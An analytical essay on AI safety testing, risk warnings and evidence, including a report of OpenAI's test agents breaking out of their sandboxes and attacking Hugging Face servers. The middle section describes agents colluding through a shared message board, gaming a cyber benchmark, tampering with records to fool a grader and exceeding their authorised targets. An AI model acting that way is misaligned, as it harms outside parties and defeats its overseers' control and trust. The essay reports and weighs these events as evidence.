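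Suppose a new model is worth $100 million a day more to the public than the one it replaces. A test that delays its release by 30 days then costs the public $3 billion. If the attack by rogue agents that Amodei fears would do $300 billion of damage, the test is worth its cost when it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point. A test that caught half of all dangerous models would be worth its cost only if more than one model in 50 was dangerous.

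This calculation supports safety testing less than Amodei would like. The benefits would almost certainly not justify a month's wait for every minor update, but they might easily justify a few days' wait for a model with new hacking skills. The calculation also covers only damage that can be measured in money. If the harm were the permanent loss of human control, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the wait.

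A regulator that has been too cautious can approve the model next month, but nobody can reverse a pandemic or recall stolen weights. This favours waiting when the tests are likely to reveal something. But delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei writes in his November essay that he went into AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. If a treatment arrives a year late, some patients will die waiting for it. Slowing every generation of models could postpone many treatments, whereas testing one model for a month before release postpones much less.

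The people making the decision may not give equal weight to the harm from delay and the harm from acting too soon. An FDA official who approves a harmful drug can expect a public scandal, while one who delays a good drug is rarely blamed for the deaths it would have prevented. An AI regulator would have the same reason to be too cautious. A developer has reason to be too hasty, because it bears much of the loss from a delay through lost sales but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

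## Are the warnings exaggerated?

How much delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is, and many critics think AI companies exaggerate it, though they mean different things by this. Some think the companies have invented the danger. Others think it is real but overstated. This seems to be the view of David Sacks, who said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". A third group thinks companies advertise a real danger because it makes their products look powerful, which could be true even if every warning were accurate.

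The evidence also varies by danger. It is strong for cyberattacks, because outsiders have tested the models and one company has suffered an attack. It is much weaker for biological weapons, and for human extinction it consists mostly of arguments and expert opinion.

### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program and must exploit a specific flaw in it. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

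Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for other agents in a system they all used. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

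The agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read the record of their work. But the agents believed that an automated grader would read that record and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. (Words like "believed" refer here to the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked.) They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked.

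Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach. According to OpenAI, agents had been passing unauthorised messages during training since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI closed that route and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

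### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he called "totally preventable". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible.

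In its report, OpenAI calls the attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their work.

Wijk and colleagues focused more on what the agents wrote while deciding whether to join. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part and another that limited what it did. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

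These accounts agree that the containment was inadequate, that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and that the agents were after a test score and had no apparent wish to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators found that the agents that tampered with records were trying to fool the grader, not the people running the test.

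The dispute is partly about what "asked" means. OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it got the answer another way. LeCun is wrong if he means these instructions, but closer to the truth if he means what training had rewarded. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards in training by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that both behaviors had become more common as training went on. But alignment researchers would call that misalignment, because training had produced a system that pursued something its developers did not intend. If LeCun does mean what training rewarded, he agrees with these researchers about what the problem is but disagrees about how serious it is.

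LeCun thinks good engineering can contain such agents. It could have stopped this attack, since a more careful company would have halted the tests in June. But the agents used previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI's repair contained them for only about a day. LeCun can reply that this reflects OpenAI's poor security rather than the difficulty of the problem. One badly contained test cannot show whether well-built containment will hold as models improve.

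OpenAI's word "outlier" is also open to question. The attack was unusually large, and in later experiments OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they had the instructions and tools it gives customers. OpenAI ran those experiments itself and describes some as preliminary. But the bad behavior came from OpenAI's ordinary training, so it could reappear elsewhere. OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to sort through the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

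The attack refutes the idea that companies have invented the danger of AI agents breaking into other people's systems. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The attack is weaker evidence for Amodei's estimate that a later swarm might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. That swarm would have to spread across the internet and resist removal, whereas this attack wound down after most of the agents suddenly stopped running.

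### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public, LeCun wrote, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. The same article quotes a leaked memo attributed to Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, which described Anthropic's narrative as "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were selling competing products, so an outside test was the obvious way to check whether the warnings were exaggerated.

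Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In *That Mythos moment*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute's job was to measure what the model could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

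| Test | April version | Newer version, May |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking puzzles | 73% solved | – |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack | Not solved | 3 of 10 |

Mythos also solved more than 85 percent of some easier puzzles, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that rival models did about as well. Mythos differed more from them in carrying out a long attack from beginning to end, and it was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the May version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower.

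Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 65 percent, so the rise from three to six might be luck. The first completions are firmer evidence, because one success is enough to show that a model can do the task.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* explains that they had no active defenders or security monitoring. The testers had explicitly told the model to attack and given it access to the network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concludes that Mythos can't reliably attack well-defended networks,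 but the tests don't settle whether it can. The tests also did not check Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The companies that maintain that software are better placed to confirm the claim.

The institute has revised its forecasts upwards. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate means nearly a threefold increase in a year, and the second almost sixfold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it is unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

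So Anthropic was right that its model, Mythos, was a large advance. Treating Mythos as a unique danger is harder to justify, since OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public. LeCun's accusation of self-delusion doesn't fit the test results, but someone who accepts those results can still think Anthropic took full advantage of the publicity.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are a harder case for the companies. In May 2025 Anthropic gave a new model stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. Models do well on written biology tests, but these don't measure manual skill or the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

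*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers, who had registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned participants to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

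Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a figure below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance.

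The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary people into capable virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. With groups of this size and so few successes, the researchers would probably have missed any improvement smaller than a tripling of the completion rate, to about 20 percent. The participants also had limited time, and the trial provides little evidence about trained scientists, who might get more from the same advice.

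The models tested were already old when the results appeared in February 2026, and the companies have since released several more capable generations. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. A company can therefore reasonably say that it cannot rule out the danger, but it would be exaggerating to say that anyone has demonstrated it.

### What AI researchers expect

Experiments can't test the risk of human extinction, so both sides cite surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences. The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and different groups saw different versions of the question.

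| Cause named in the question | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. About two-thirds also thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones.

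These numbers are less reliable than they look. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet the median answer for the first was twice as high. The wording evidently influenced people who had no settled estimate. "Disempowerment" also covers outcomes in which everyone survives, so it is wrong to report the answers as the chance that AI kills everyone.

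Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and worried researchers may well have been more likely to respond. If everyone who did not reply would have put the danger below 10 percent, the share of all those invited who put it at 10 percent or more would fall to between 6 and 8 percent. There is no reason to think that they would all have answered that way.

In a smaller survey that Field published in 2025, 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing that a risk deserves concern is a much weaker commitment than estimating its probability, and the 111 volunteers may not represent AI experts as a whole.

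"Superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. But both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would perform at gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the experts put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Their low estimates of extinction may still be right, because progress in mathematics doesn't show that models will escape human control.

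Even the lowest of these medians is high enough to matter. In the earlier example, a one-year delay saved lives overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. The delay would have to remove about a thirtieth of the risk if the superforecasters are right, but only a four-hundredth if the true figure is 5 percent. Someone who accepts these numbers and still opposes delay has to argue that it would barely reduce the risk or that its other drawbacks are very serious.

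### Does fear sell?

The investor Gavin Baker thinks Amodei's warnings have hurt the AI industry. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reports that Baker blamed him in August for fuelling the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres across the United States. Baker asked him to present the technology more positively, and Amodei answered with a long post defending how Anthropic talks about risk. LeCun was even harsher, calling the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and saying that Amodei and Altman had left the public terrified.

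Many Americans distrust AI. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March 2026, 46 percent had a negative view of it and 26 percent a positive one. A Gallup survey in spring 2025 found that 60 percent of adults distrusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, while 31 percent trusted it at least somewhat. In the same survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question mentioned no other drawback, so support might be lower for a rule that delayed a medical treatment or raised prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, described a backlash that was starting to turn violent, including an attack with a Molotov cocktail.

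It is less clear that the warnings caused this unease. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, then hardly moved, and was 50 percent in June 2025. The statement on extinction appeared during that rise, but ChatGPT was also spreading quickly, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from people's experience of the product. In 2025 Pew asked people who considered the risks to society high why they did, and the most common reason, given by 27 percent, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Most of the public's unease would probably remain if Amodei stopped talking about extinction.

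Even if warnings make AI unpopular with voters, they could still help Anthropic sell it, because voters and customers are different audiences. A bank's head of security who hears that Mythos can find thousands of hidden flaws may want to use it before an attacker does. An investor may conclude that Anthropic is ahead. Most of Anthropic's growth has come from businesses, so it can lose public goodwill without losing many sales. If voters block data centres or demand strict laws, every developer suffers, while the company that gave the warning gets most of the credit for honesty. Warnings could therefore benefit Anthropic and still harm the industry, so Baker has reason to object to them.

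LeCun has offered both explanations. In May, he made his remark about chief executives' "vested interest" while discussing predictions of job losses, Fortune (2026) reported. By October he was calling the warnings terrible marketing. The two positions can be reconciled, since people often come to believe what it suits them to say. But if the warnings are as bad for business as LeCun now says, they are poor evidence of a sales strategy.

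Some warnings do work as advertising, mainly those that describe what a product can do. A company's claim that its model can break into a corporate network is frightening, but it also makes the model sound capable. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is much harder to explain this way, because it gives customers no reason to think better of Claude. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face contains both kinds of material, describing agents skilled enough to attack "hardened production environments" as well as weeks of missed alarms.

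Some staff also seem frightened themselves. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun may be right that their fear is excessive, but it is unlikely to be a marketing tactic.
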